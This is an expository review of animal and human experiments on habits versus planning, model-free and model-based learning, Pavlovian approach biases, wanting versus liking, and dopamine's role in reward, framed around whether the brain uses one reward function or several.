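The lever delivers no pellets during the test. If it did, the rat would soon find them disgusting and learn by trial and error to stop pressing. Without pellets, the rat can adjust to the spoiled food only by combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Any rat will slow down once a lever stops delivering food, so the experimenter compares pressing for the spoiled food with pressing for a food that is still good.

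After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food. After extensive training, they keep pressing for it, which is the classic evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that long training doesn't always have this effect, even in animals.

*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) describes a version with two levers. In separate sessions, a rat learns to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. It then eats its fill of one food and gets both levers together for the first time, with neither delivering anything. Rats usually press the lever for the other food more. A general loss of energy or appetite could not explain this, because it would reduce pressing on both levers.

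When a rat keeps pressing for a spoiled food, the result is harder to interpret. The rat may have a strong habit, or it may have an ordinary habit and be bad at planning. The test measures the balance between habit and planning, so researchers need other evidence to tell which has changed.

### Damage to the striatum

Lesions provide some of that evidence. In their summary of the rat experiments, Mannella and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the part that researchers link to planning, press both levers about equally after eating their fill of one food. This happens whether the damage comes before or after training, so the region seems necessary both for learning to act on an outcome's value and for doing so later.

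Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which researchers link to habit, has the opposite effect. Rats keep adjusting to the food's value even after training that would make other rats insensitive to it. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, interpret the lesion studies as showing that each system can operate fairly independently when the other's brain areas are damaged. The opposite effects make this interpretation more convincing, because striatal damage that simply made rats slower or duller should not make overtrained rats more responsive to the food's value.

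Planning has several parts, and lesions can disrupt one without the others. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, a frontal region, prevents the devaluation effect only if it occurs before training, so the region seems to help rats learn what they need for planning but not use it later. Silencing part of the amygdala while a rat eats its fill also prevents the effect, but silencing it afterwards does not. The rat apparently needs the amygdala to record that the food has become less attractive, but can then use that record without it.

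Planning therefore also depends on stored information. If a rat cannot update its record of how good a food is, its plans will be as outdated as its habits.

### Which controller takes charge

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation for why practice shifts control from plans to habits. They identified habit with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. In their account, each controller estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the controller with the less uncertain estimate determines the choice.

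Planning makes good use of limited experience. After a few presses, a rat knows that the lever brings pellets, and it can combine this with anything else it learns about pellets. But working through an action's consequences introduces errors, particularly when the action is many steps from the reward, and practice does not remove them all. Stored values are less reliable at first because they build up slowly from prediction errors. If the environment stays the same, they eventually become precise, and the animal can use them without planning.

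Suppose that after n rewarded presses the uncertainty of the stored value is 4/n and that of the planned value is 1/n + 0.1, where the 0.1 stands for errors in working out the plan. After 10 presses, the uncertainties are 0.4 for the stored value and 0.2 for the planned one, so the plan controls behaviour. After 100 presses, they are 0.04 and 0.11, so the habit takes over. These numbers are only illustrative, but they produce the crossover that the theory requires, at 30 presses.

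Devaluing the food in another cage changes neither the stored value of pressing the lever nor the uncertainty about that value, so an overtrained rat will keep acting on a precise but outdated estimate.

The account also implies that planning should keep more of its influence when rewards keep changing. People may also learn when planning is worth the effort. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide the balance between the two kinds of control.

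Comparing uncertainties makes sense only if both controllers estimate the same thing. When two thermometers disagree, it is reasonable to trust the more precise one, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a thermometer and a humidity gauge. Daw, Niv and Dayan's account therefore assumes that habit and planning estimate the same total of future reward, and so doesn't provide independent evidence that they do.

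### One trial of the two-step task

Devaluation gives the experimenter one brief opportunity to separate a stored value from a plan. Daw and colleagues designed a task that can separate the two repeatedly in people. On each trial, a person chooses between two Tibetan characters, A and B. Character A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, while B does the reverse. On either screen, the person chooses between two more characters, and the chosen one either pays money or doesn't. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so people have to keep learning which choices are best.

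Suppose a person chooses A, gets the blue screen, which is the rare result, and wins money there. Before the trial, every option had a value of 0.5. The payment counts as 1, and the learning rate is 0.5.

A simple model-free controller reinforces the choices that came before the money. The value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the value of B stays at 0.5. A model-based controller raises the value of the winning option on the blue screen to 0.75, then calculates how likely each first choice is to lead there. B usually leads to the blue screen, so the win raises B's value above A's.

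| | Value of A | Value of B | Better first choice next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free control | 0.75 | 0.5 | A |
| Model-based control | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 | B |

If A had led to the pink screen as usual and the person had won there, both controllers would have favoured A. A reward that follows a rare transition is therefore useful for telling the two controllers apart.

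Both controllers record the payment and value it at 1. Their outputs differ here only because they credit the payment to different first choices.

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people, each over 201 trials. If people had relied only on stored values, winning would have made them more likely to repeat their first choice after either kind of transition, whereas planning alone would have reversed that effect after a rare one. People's choices showed both influences. Winning generally led them to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare. The best-fitting model took a weighted average of the two values, with a median weight of 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones. With those weights, the values in the example are 0.68 for A and 0.57 for B, so a typical participant would lean towards A.

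People varied a good deal. The general effect of winning was reliably positive in 14 of the 17, the effect that indicates planning was positive in 10, and seven people showed both.

The participants did the task in a brain scanner, and Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow only model-free prediction errors. For each relevant moment, they calculated the model-free error and how much it would differ if the prediction had come from planning. This difference explained some striatal activity that the model-free error alone did not, and it explained more in people whose choices showed more planning.

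The evidence for this mixture has limits. Brain scans measure changes in blood flow, which in the striatum reflect inputs from the cortex and local activity as well as dopamine. Daw and colleagues therefore could not tell whether dopamine carried the planning part of the signal. When they looked separately at activity at the start of each trial, they found the marker of model-free learning but no significant marker of planning across the group, although the planning marker varied with how much each person planned.

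Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train habits. If the brain uses planned values to calculate prediction errors, stored values will come to include the results of past planning, and a person could later follow the plan without planning again. The two controllers would then share some estimates as well as rewards, which would fit badly with the idea of two self-contained systems with separate goals.

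### Clearer instructions

The 61 per cent figure looks less secure now than in 2011. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, people gained little from planning in the original version of the task. Some people who could plan well may therefore not have bothered to.

A more serious possibility is that some people planned with a mistaken idea of how the task worked. Suppose a participant thinks that choosing A makes payment more likely whichever screen follows. After choosing A, seeing the blue screen and winning, she will plan to choose A again. The standard analysis will count this choice as model-free, even though she reasoned from a model, because her model was wrong.

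Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people more detailed instructions to help them understand the task better. Participants' choices were mainly model-based and showed little, if any, simple model-free influence. An earlier presentation of the work, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes two versions that used a story to explain the rare transitions, one about a magic carpet (21 participants) and one about a spaceship (24 participants). *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, a preprint of the 2020 paper, also reports evidence that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

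These findings make it hard to treat the fitted weight as a measure of how habitual a person's behaviour is. They are weaker evidence against stored action values in general. Clear instructions give people the model that planning requires, so we would also expect more planning under Daw, Niv and Dayan's account. The drifting rewards favour planning too. People might still rely on stored values in a familiar setting where nobody has explained the rules and little has changed for years.

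### Trying to train habits in people

Long training should provide such a setting, but the rat result has been hard to reproduce in people. In an often-cited success from 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for snacks. After one day of training, people pressed less for a snack once they had eaten their fill of it, but after three days they kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues report five experiments, carried out between 2011 and 2016, that failed to show this effect of training.

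| What people worked for | Number of people | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Tokens worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1 or 3 days |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days |

In the shock experiment, people learned to press a foot pedal to protect each wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. Responses to that wrist's cue fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference. The effect of training length was closest to significant in the noise experiment (p = 0.062), but the pattern did not fit the theory, because the people with the most training adjusted, if anything,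 better than those with a moderate amount.

The two snack experiments closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, although neither took place in a scanner. In the corn-chip experiment, people trained for three days pressed a key about 8,600 times on average during training, compared with about 1,900 times for those trained for one day. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups pressed less for it and more for the other. The gap between these changes was 0.66 presses a second after one day of training and 0.84 after three, so longer training showed no sign of making people less sensitive to value.

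These failures show that a few days of repetition do not reliably create habits of this kind in the laboratory, but they don't show that people have no habits. After a few days of pressing a key for snacks, an undergraduate may still be thinking about the snacks, whereas someone who has locked the same front door every morning for ten years has had far more practice and probably does it while thinking about something else.

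Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved training to a game on participants' phones and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they got more training and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour rather than habit. If that result holds up, researchers cannot use a choice-task measure of model-free learning to measure habit.

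*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding after a session of about an hour. Around half of the participants were excluded in the first version of the task, and around 30 per cent in a revised version. Nobody had yet checked whether people who responded inflexibly in this task also did so in other habit tasks or in everyday life.

The failures also affect how to interpret clinical research. Earlier studies found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder adjusted less after devaluation. If the tests are insensitive to how much people have practised, weak goal-directed control explains this result better than unusually strong habits do. De Wit and colleagues favour that interpretation.

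### A cue for worthless money

Another challenge comes from responses that people never practised with the cue that prompts them. In *Motivational control of habits*, the preregistered brain-imaging study, 41 people played stockbrokers. They learned which shapes went with which of three invented currencies, and separately learned which button earned each currency. When a shape then appeared, people pressed the button for its currency more often, although the shapes had no effect on what they earned. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. It looks like a good candidate for an automatic response, because the cue makes people press more without giving them a reason to.

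The researchers then announced that one currency had become worthless. The shape paired with that currency no longer significantly increased pressing for it, while the other shapes worked as before. Activity fell in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the putamen and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region linked to cognitive control. The researchers had expected activity in the cingulate region to rise, because they thought the worthless currency's cue would produce an automatic urge that people would have to suppress.

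The cue's effect disappeared, which is good evidence that people could take the outcome's current value into account while responding to the cue. The imaging results are harder to interpret because the biggest change in activity was in response to a neutral shape whose meaning had stayed the same, and the researchers could not explain it. The study also did not test habits that develop through long practice, so it cannot overturn the evidence from overtrained rats.

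The strength of the devaluation also seems to matter. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed such experiments and found that cue-driven responses survived weak devaluation, such as eating one's fill, but largely disappeared when the outcome lost all its value. In one experiment described in the stockbroker study, researchers gave lemonade a foul taste. People stopped responding to its cue if they would have to drink it straight away, but not if they would drink it later. People may therefore sometimes seem indifferent to value only because they have too little reason to change what they are doing. This explains less convincingly why overtrained rats kept pressing for food that had made them ill.

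### Habits without values

So far, this report has treated a habit as a response that depends on a stored value. In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig revive an older idea that a situation can trigger a habit without the animal evaluating any outcome. In their computational model, taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again. The action prediction error has a similar effect in Greenstreet and colleagues' account of the tail of the striatum.

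Ordinary devaluation cannot distinguish the two theories, because making an overtrained rat sick in another cage will change neither a stored value of 1 nor a strong tendency to press. A better test would vary reward while keeping repetition constant. If a rat has pressed two levers 500 times each, but one gave twice as much food, a habit that depends on stored values should favour that lever, while a habit that depends only on repetition should be equally strong for both.

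*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) separated repetition from value in people and found that choosing an option more often during training made the habit stronger. This kind of habit was only weakly related to the usual measures of habit, which depend on value. The result supports a role for repetition but doesn't rule out stored values, since both may operate in the same brain.

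If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, habit shouldn't count as a valuation system. A conflict between habit and planning would then not be evidence of two reward functions, because only planning would involve valuation.

### How two controllers can share one reward function

Even if habits do contain values, a disagreement between habit and planning need not involve different rewards. Suppose that a pellet was worth 1 to a rat during training and is worth −1 now that pellets have made it ill. The lever always used to deliver a pellet. The two controllers estimate the value of pressing in different ways:

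stored value = a running average of the rewards that pressing has brought = 1

planned value = chance of a pellet × present reward from a pellet = 1 × (−1) = −1

The stored value and the planned value come from the same reward function, which assigned 1 to a pellet when the rat was well and −1 after the illness. The stored value is still 1 because the rat learned it before the illness. If the lever delivers pellets again and the rat eats them, then with a learning rate of 0.5 the stored value will fall from 1 to 0, then to −0.5 and −0.75. With more experience, it will approach the planned value of −1.

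The difference matters for the proposal to treat the planning system's preferences as a person's true values. Overriding a habit that is merely out of date corrects a mistake about what will serve the person, but overriding one that serves a different reward function takes one side in a conflict over what is good for her. The planning system can also be wrong, as it was in participants who misunderstood the two-step task.

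Different reward functions should produce differences in choice that further experience does not remove. To test for this, an experimenter could train rats with two foods, using one group with damage to the dorsomedial striatum and another with damage to the dorsolateral striatum. Both groups would eat both foods many times. They would also be kept equally hungry, because bodily needs can change a cue's value without new learning, as they do with a cue for salt in salt-deprived rats. If one group still settled on pellets and the other on sugar solution, out-of-date estimates could not easily explain the difference. The experimenter would also have to show that the lesions had not changed how the foods tasted.

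The two-step task could provide a similar test in people without brain damage. Some wins would earn money and others juice. The general tendency to repeat a rewarded choice would measure how much each reward counts for model-free control, and the effect of rare transitions would measure how much it counts for planning. Juice might have twice the effect of money on the first measure but only half the effect on the second. A difference in overall learning rate could not explain that reversal, because it would make both rewards count for more or both count for less. If the participants clearly understood the task, the reversal would be fairly strong evidence that the two controllers weigh rewards differently. Daw and colleagues paid only in money, so their experiment could not have revealed such a difference.

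## Approach reflexes, wanting and liking

Some innate Pavlovian responses, unlike outdated habits, persist through long experience even though they make the animal lose the food it is after. They therefore look like better evidence that the brain has more than one reward function.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a cup of food they had learned to eat from. A motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so it got further away when they ran towards it and closer when they backed off. A chick that started 7.6 centimetres from the cup could reach it by backing off 7.6 centimetres, because the cup would travel 15.2 centimetres. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did,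 so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. In one version only the cup moved, and in the other the chick's visible surroundings moved with it. The chicks that needed to walk away from the cup reached it on 35 per cent of trials in the first version and 22 per cent in the second. The comparison groups reached it on 99 and 94 per cent. At the end, Hershberger disconnected the tracking device and gave every chick ten trials with a stationary cup. All four groups reached it on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks had no trouble walking to food.

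One chick in the harder version succeeded by stepping sideways along the runway with its head up, apparently watching a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the cup. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. Whenever it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away as the others did. In the version where only the cup moved, every chick that had to walk away from the cup improved at first but then got worse. These chicks learned to walk to a piece of tape that marked the meeting point and then turn to eat. Later they began to turn too soon, and the cup retreated.

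Hershberger explained these results without appealing to the value of food. He argued that animals move to bring about a view they intend, such as a cup that looms larger, and that his apparatus made their usual corrections increase the error. One chick gives his account some support. It became afraid of the moving cup after the cup struck it several times, but it could not get away from the cup either. The experiment alone therefore can't show that the prediction of food made the chicks approach.

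Pigeons provide cleaner evidence, because nothing in their surroundings moves. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006), which does count the chicks' failure as Pavlovian, describes the experiments. If a key on the wall lights up when food is about to arrive, pigeons start to peck the key, although the food would come anyway. In 1969 Williams and Williams made each peck cancel the food on that trial. Their pigeons pecked less but did not stop, and so lost food. Since food never followed a peck, reward for pecking cannot explain why they kept doing it.

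### An innate response added to a learned value

In a standard reinforcement learning model, pecking and holding back are just two actions, and the learner comes to prefer whichever earns more. Dayan and colleagues proposed that the two actions are not on an equal footing, because pecking is also the pigeon's innate response to a cue for food. In its simplest form, the idea is:

action weight = learned value of the action + bias × cue value

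The last term applies only to the innate response. Suppose the pigeon has learned that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0, and that its bias is 2. If it has lately been getting food on 80 per cent of trials, the lit key is worth 0.8:

weight of holding back = 1

weight of pecking = 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

When the pigeon pecks the lit key, it loses the food. As food becomes rarer, the key's value falls. Once that value is below 0.5, the weight of pecking drops below 1, so the pigeon holds back and earns food, which raises the key's value again. The pigeon ends up eating on about half of the trials.

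In Dayan and colleagues' own version, choices are partly random, and the weights on the learned and innate parts add up to 1. Their simulated pigeon almost always held back when the innate part had 20 per cent of the weight, but held back on only about 40 per cent of trials when the innate part had 80 per cent.

The bias can also help. If the experimenter rewards pecking instead, the innate response and the learned value favour the same action, and the pigeon learns faster than it would from reward alone. Evolution could therefore have favoured a strong bias even though it sometimes does harm. Wolfgang Köhler's dogs, which Dayan and colleagues also discuss, show both the benefit and the harm. The dogs ran round a curved fence to reach the food behind it when he released them far away, but when he released them close to the fence, they ran straight towards the food and failed to reach it.

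The pigeon in the example knows that pecking is worth nothing, so more experience won't help it. The model contains only one reward, the food, even though the pecking looks like a sign of a second reward function. The approach response depends on that reward, because food gives the lit key its value, but the response doesn't reliably earn the pigeon more food. Persistence therefore isn't enough to establish a second reward function. A researcher would also have to rule out a single reward function that feeds into a fixed response.

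Dayan and colleagues have some independent evidence that the two kinds of control share goals. Animals will learn to press a lever that brings no food if it switches on a light that used to accompany food. The light therefore has value both for learned action, which switches it on, and for the innate response, which is to walk up to it.

On Dayan and colleagues' account, the smell of cheese pastries could pull the dieter towards the tray even if every system in her brain gave the pastries the same reward. The pull looks short-sighted because people and animals can only approach things that are nearby. In a popular alternative explanation of temptation, an emotional system with short-term goals competes with a deliberative system that also has long-term ones. Dayan and colleagues do not claim that approach explains all impatience, since people also discount delays in irregular ways in abstract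 tasks, where there is nothing to approach.

### Holding still for money

People show a similar bias when they have to learn whether to act. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) showed 47 adults one of four abstract pictures on each trial. A circle then appeared on one side of the screen, and the person either pressed the button for that side or did nothing. Each picture had a correct response, which people had to learn by trial and error. The correct response brought the better outcome 80 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 20 per cent.

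| Correct response to the picture | Cue value | Effect of an innate bias |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win £1 | Positive | Helps |
| Hold still to win £1 | Positive | Hinders |
| Press to avoid losing £1 | Negative | Hinders |
| Hold still to avoid losing £1 | Negative | Helps |

People learned to press better when pressing won them money than when it prevented a loss, and learned to hold still better when doing so prevented a loss. Overall they learned equally well from wins and losses, so the pattern does not mean that either mattered more to them. *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance*, a 2024 study that used money and electric shocks, found a similar gap. Its participants responded correctly on 81.1 per cent of trials when they had to press to win, but on only 65.1 per cent when they had to hold still to win.

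Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models of how people chose. The best one gave holding still its learned value and calculated the weight of pressing as:

weight of pressing = learned value of pressing + general tendency to press + bias × cue value

Suppose a person has learned that holding still for a picture is worth 0.8 and pressing is worth 0.2. The picture itself is worth 0.8, her general tendency to press is 0.2, and her bias is 0.6. The weight of pressing is 0.2 + 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.88, which is more than 0.8, so she will tend to press even though she has learned that holding still is worth more. Winning more often by holding still strengthens the urge to press, because it raises the value of the picture.

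Of the 47 people, 26 overcame the bias well enough to meet Guitart-Masip and colleagues' standard for having learned all four responses, which included being right at least 80 per cent of the time in every condition during the second half. Among the 30 people who did the task in a scanner, those who met the standard showed more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region linked to stopping a response, when the correct response to a picture was to hold still.

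The winning model updates the value of the picture and the values of the actions from the same wins and losses, so one reward function is enough to produce the bias. That isn't evidence that the brain has only one, because Guitart-Masip and colleagues did not fit a version that weights wins and losses differently for the picture than for the actions.

The scans could not separate the two kinds of value either, because both rose and fell together during the task. Activity in the striatum and the dopamine regions of the midbrain increased with the learned value of pressing and decreased with the learned value of holding still, so it seemed to reflect a mixture of value and movement.

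In *Functional magnetic resonance imaging signatures of Pavlovian and instrumental valuation systems*, Queirazza, Steele and colleagues (2023) added trials on which a picture led to an outcome without the person doing anything. These trials changed the value of the picture but not of any action. In 40 people, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the value of the picture, while activity in the supplementary motor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, followed the learned values of the actions. Changes in the motor signal were associated with choosing correctly when the two kinds of value conflicted. The design only partly separated them, because outcomes on the other trials still depended on what people did. We also can't infer much about reward functions from this study, since both regions could have learned from the same payments.

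Acting on a cue may also make it more attractive, whereas in the simple formula only outcomes can change a cue's value. In *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, a 2026 study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, participants finished a similar task and then chose between pairs of the cues they had seen. They preferred cues that had required a press, and differences in what they had earned from the cues could not explain the preference.

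A cue can also set off several responses that depend on value to different degrees. In *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, Pool, Pauli and colleagues taught 29 people that certain images predicted a sweet or a salty snack on the left or right of a screen. People then ate their fill of one snack. Their pupils' response fell more for the images that predicted that snack than for those that predicted the other. The researchers found no clear change in how long people looked at the side where a snack was due. This makes sense if looking depends on where the snack will appear and the pupil response depends on how good it is.

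More surprisingly, imaging showed that a region covering part of the ventral striatum, which had tracked reward prediction errors during training, responded differently to cues for the two snacks after the meal. Stored values could not have changed by then, because people saw no more deliveries of the snack they had tired of. The cue value in the formula may therefore be more up to date than a habit's stored value.

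### Approaching the cue or the food tray

Rats respond differently to a cue for food. When a lever slides into the cage shortly before a pellet drops into a tray, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray. Neither group has to do anything to get the pellet, and the lever predicts it equally well for both.

Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *A selective role for dopamine in reward learning*, studied ordinary rats and two bred lines, one that consistently approached the lever and one that consistently approached the tray. As the lever-approaching rats learned, their dopamine response moved from the pellet to the lever, as a reward prediction error should. In the tray-approaching rats, the pellet kept producing a dopamine response throughout training, although their behaviour showed they had learned that the lever predicted the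 pellet.

The researchers then blocked dopamine receptors with the drug flupentixol before each of seven training sessions. Both kinds of rat stopped making their usual response. The drug might have just made them less active, so the researchers tested them without it in the next session. The lever-approaching rats behaved like untrained rats on their first day, so the drug had stopped them from learning. The tray-approaching rats went to the tray, so they had learned that the lever predicted food while the drug was suppressing their response.

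*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, argues that these results fit badly with the idea that dopamine carries only a prediction error. If it did, two rats that had learned the same prediction should have similar dopamine responses. The review supports the theory that dopamine makes the cue itself attractive to the animal. It also reports that silencing dopamine neurons while the cue is present prevents rats from learning to approach the cue but not from learning to approach the food.

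Later work makes the contrast less sharp. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) used drugs that each block only one type of dopamine receptor. Blocking D1 receptors impaired learning of both responses, while blocking D2 receptors impaired only learning to approach the cue. The experiments used a lever to produce cue approach and a click to produce tray approach, so the cues differed as well as the responses. Even so, the results cast doubt on the conclusion that tray approach needs no dopamine. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* (2025) also supports a larger role for D2 receptors in cue approach than in tray approach. Rats with more sensitive D2 receptors approached the cue more, but their sensitivity did not predict how much they approached the tray.

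According to *An Animal Model of Genetic Vulnerability to Behavioral Disinhibition* (Flagel, Robinson and colleagues, 2009), the bred lines also differ in impulsive behaviour, in how readily they take drugs, and in their dopamine systems. A difference between the lines may therefore have causes other than how attractive the animals find a cue.

A single reward function can account for all of this. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* simulates both kinds of rat with two learning systems, one that plans and one that attaches stored values to features such as the lever and the tray. Both systems learn from the same reward, a food pellet, and the rats differ in how much weight each system gets. But the rats' behavior does show that we can't infer how strongly a cue attracts an animal from how well it predicts reward alone.

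### How a rat shows what it likes

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use "wanting" for the pull of a cue or reward on behaviour, and "liking" for the pleasure taken in the reward when it arrives. Wanting in this sense needn't involve considered desire. A dieter may feel drawn to a pastry that, on reflection, she doesn't want.

To measure liking separately from wanting, researchers need a reward that the animal doesn't have to pursue. They run a solution through a fine tube into a rat's mouth, film its face from below, and count the rat's reactions in slow-motion playback. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head and wipe its face. Human babies and other primates make similar faces to sweet and bitter tastes.

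Rats still make these faces after surgeons have cut the connections between the forebrain and the brainstem. A tongue movement could therefore be a reflex without any feeling of pleasure, so we can't tell what a rat feels by scoring its faces. But the faces depend on the rat's past experience as well as the chemistry of the food. A rat that used to lick its lips at the taste of sugar will gape at it after sugar has been followed by illness, so the faces are a reasonable measure of how the rat currently evaluates the taste.

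In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) used this method on rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum. Rats with this much damage starve beside their food unless someone feeds them by tube. Yet they still made the usual positive faces to sugar and negative faces to quinine. They also learned to dislike a sweet taste when the researchers paired it with illness. The rats no longer pursued food, but they still showed liking and at least one kind of learning about value.

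The tiny amount of dopamine that remained might have been enough for liking, so these results don't prove that liking doesn't require dopamine. But they make it very unlikely that the amount of dopamine in the striatum determines how much a rat likes sugar, because the rats lost enough dopamine to stop eating, yet their facial reactions to sugar didn't change.

Opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and some of the brain's own signals, affect liking more directly. In *Hedonic hot spot in nucleus accumbens shell*, Peciña and Berridge (2005) injected an opioid drug into different points of the medial shell, part of the nucleus accumbens. In one area of about a cubic millimetre, the drug made rats show more positive facial reactions to sugar. Injections anywhere in the medial shell made them eat more. An opioid could therefore make a rat eat more without making it show more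 pleasure. The findings support a difference between wanting and liking, but not the simpler idea that dopamine controls wanting and opioids control liking.

### Addiction and a corrupted teaching signal

Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs make the dopamine system increasingly sensitive to drugs and to the cues that accompany them. A person may then want a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less. This would help explain why people can crave a drug they say no longer gives them much pleasure, and why a familiar street corner can trigger a relapse long after withdrawal is over.

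Some evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease who compulsively take more levodopa, a drug the body turns into dopamine, than they need. Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Compulsive drug use linked to sensitized ventral striatal dopamine transmission*, found that a dose of levodopa released more dopamine in the ventral striatum of these patients than in other patients. The amount released was correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it. This is only a correlation, and people may not be good at telling wanting from liking on a questionnaire.

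Addiction can also arise in a model with a single reward function if a drug interferes with the teaching signal. In *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004), David Redish supposed that a drug which releases dopamine adds an amount D to the prediction error, and that learning cannot cancel this amount:

error after the drug = the larger of (ordinary error + D) and D

If D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, each dose adds at least 0.1 to the value of taking the drug, however high that value already is. The person comes to pursue the drug far more than its actual reward justifies. On this view, excessive wanting is a mistake about how much reward the drug will bring, so explaining it doesn't require a second rule for what counts as reward.

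If a drug always produces a positive prediction error, an animal should learn about a new cue even when an older cue already predicts the drug, so blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur. The simple version of the model is therefore probably wrong for cocaine, though a drug could still exaggerate errors less permanently.

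### Dopamine and the pleasure of music

Most of the evidence that dopamine does not affect liking comes from rats tasting sugar. Ferreri and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, tested this in people listening to music. Twenty-seven people each took a different pill in each of three sessions: levodopa, risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which pill was which. People rated their pleasure as they listened, while the researchers recorded changes in their skin's electrical conductance. To measure motivation, the researchers asked how much of their own money people would spend on the songs.

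Compared with placebo, levodopa increased both pleasure and motivation, and risperidone reduced both. These opposite effects make the result more convincing, because drowsiness or restlessness caused by one drug could not explain both. If dopamine affected only wanting, pleasure ratings should not have changed.

Several explanations could reconcile this result with the rat studies. Enjoying music depends heavily on anticipating what comes next, so the pleasure of listening may include a good deal of wanting. Dopamine may also affect pleasure in abstract things without affecting the pleasure of a sweet taste. Or the ratings may measure something different from what a rat's facial reactions measure, since a person who is more eager to hear a song may report enjoying it more. The drugs reached the whole brain, and risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, so the study can't show where or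 exactly how the effect arose. It is still good evidence against the view that dopamine never contributes to pleasure in people.

### What a single number would measure

These experiments changed pursuit and pleasure in several combinations.

| What the researchers did | Pursuit | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Removed nearly all dopamine from rats' striatum | Collapsed | Unchanged |
| Injected an opioid at the hotspot in rats | Rose | Rose |
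| Injected an opioid elsewhere in the medial shell | Rose | Did not rise |
| Gave people levodopa before music | Rose | Rose |
| Gave people risperidone before music | Fell | Fell |

Anyone who describes such an animal with one reward number has to decide what the number measures. If it measures pursuit, food has almost no value to a rat that has lost its dopamine, even though sugar still produces all the signs of pleasure. A number that measures pleasure would not predict that the same rat will starve beside its food. In the error formula, reward is a third quantity, the one that learning depends on. It can also differ from pursuit, since Flagel and colleagues' tray-approaching rats stopped going to the tray under flupentixol but kept learning about the food.

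The natural reply is that pursuit, pleasure and learning are separate uses of one underlying evaluation. The brain might assign sugar a value of 1 and then use that value to adjust the rat's expectations, to produce the face it makes, and to drive its movements. Damage to one use would leave the others intact, just as a broken speedometer doesn't change how fast a car is going. In its simplest form:

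strength of pursuit = gain × value

A healthy rat might have a gain of 1, and a dopamine-depleted rat a gain of 0.02. Sugar would be worth 1 to both rats, but that value would hardly motivate the second one to act. Dayan and colleagues make a similar argument about approach reflexes, saying that Pavlovian and learned control use different actions to pursue the same goals.

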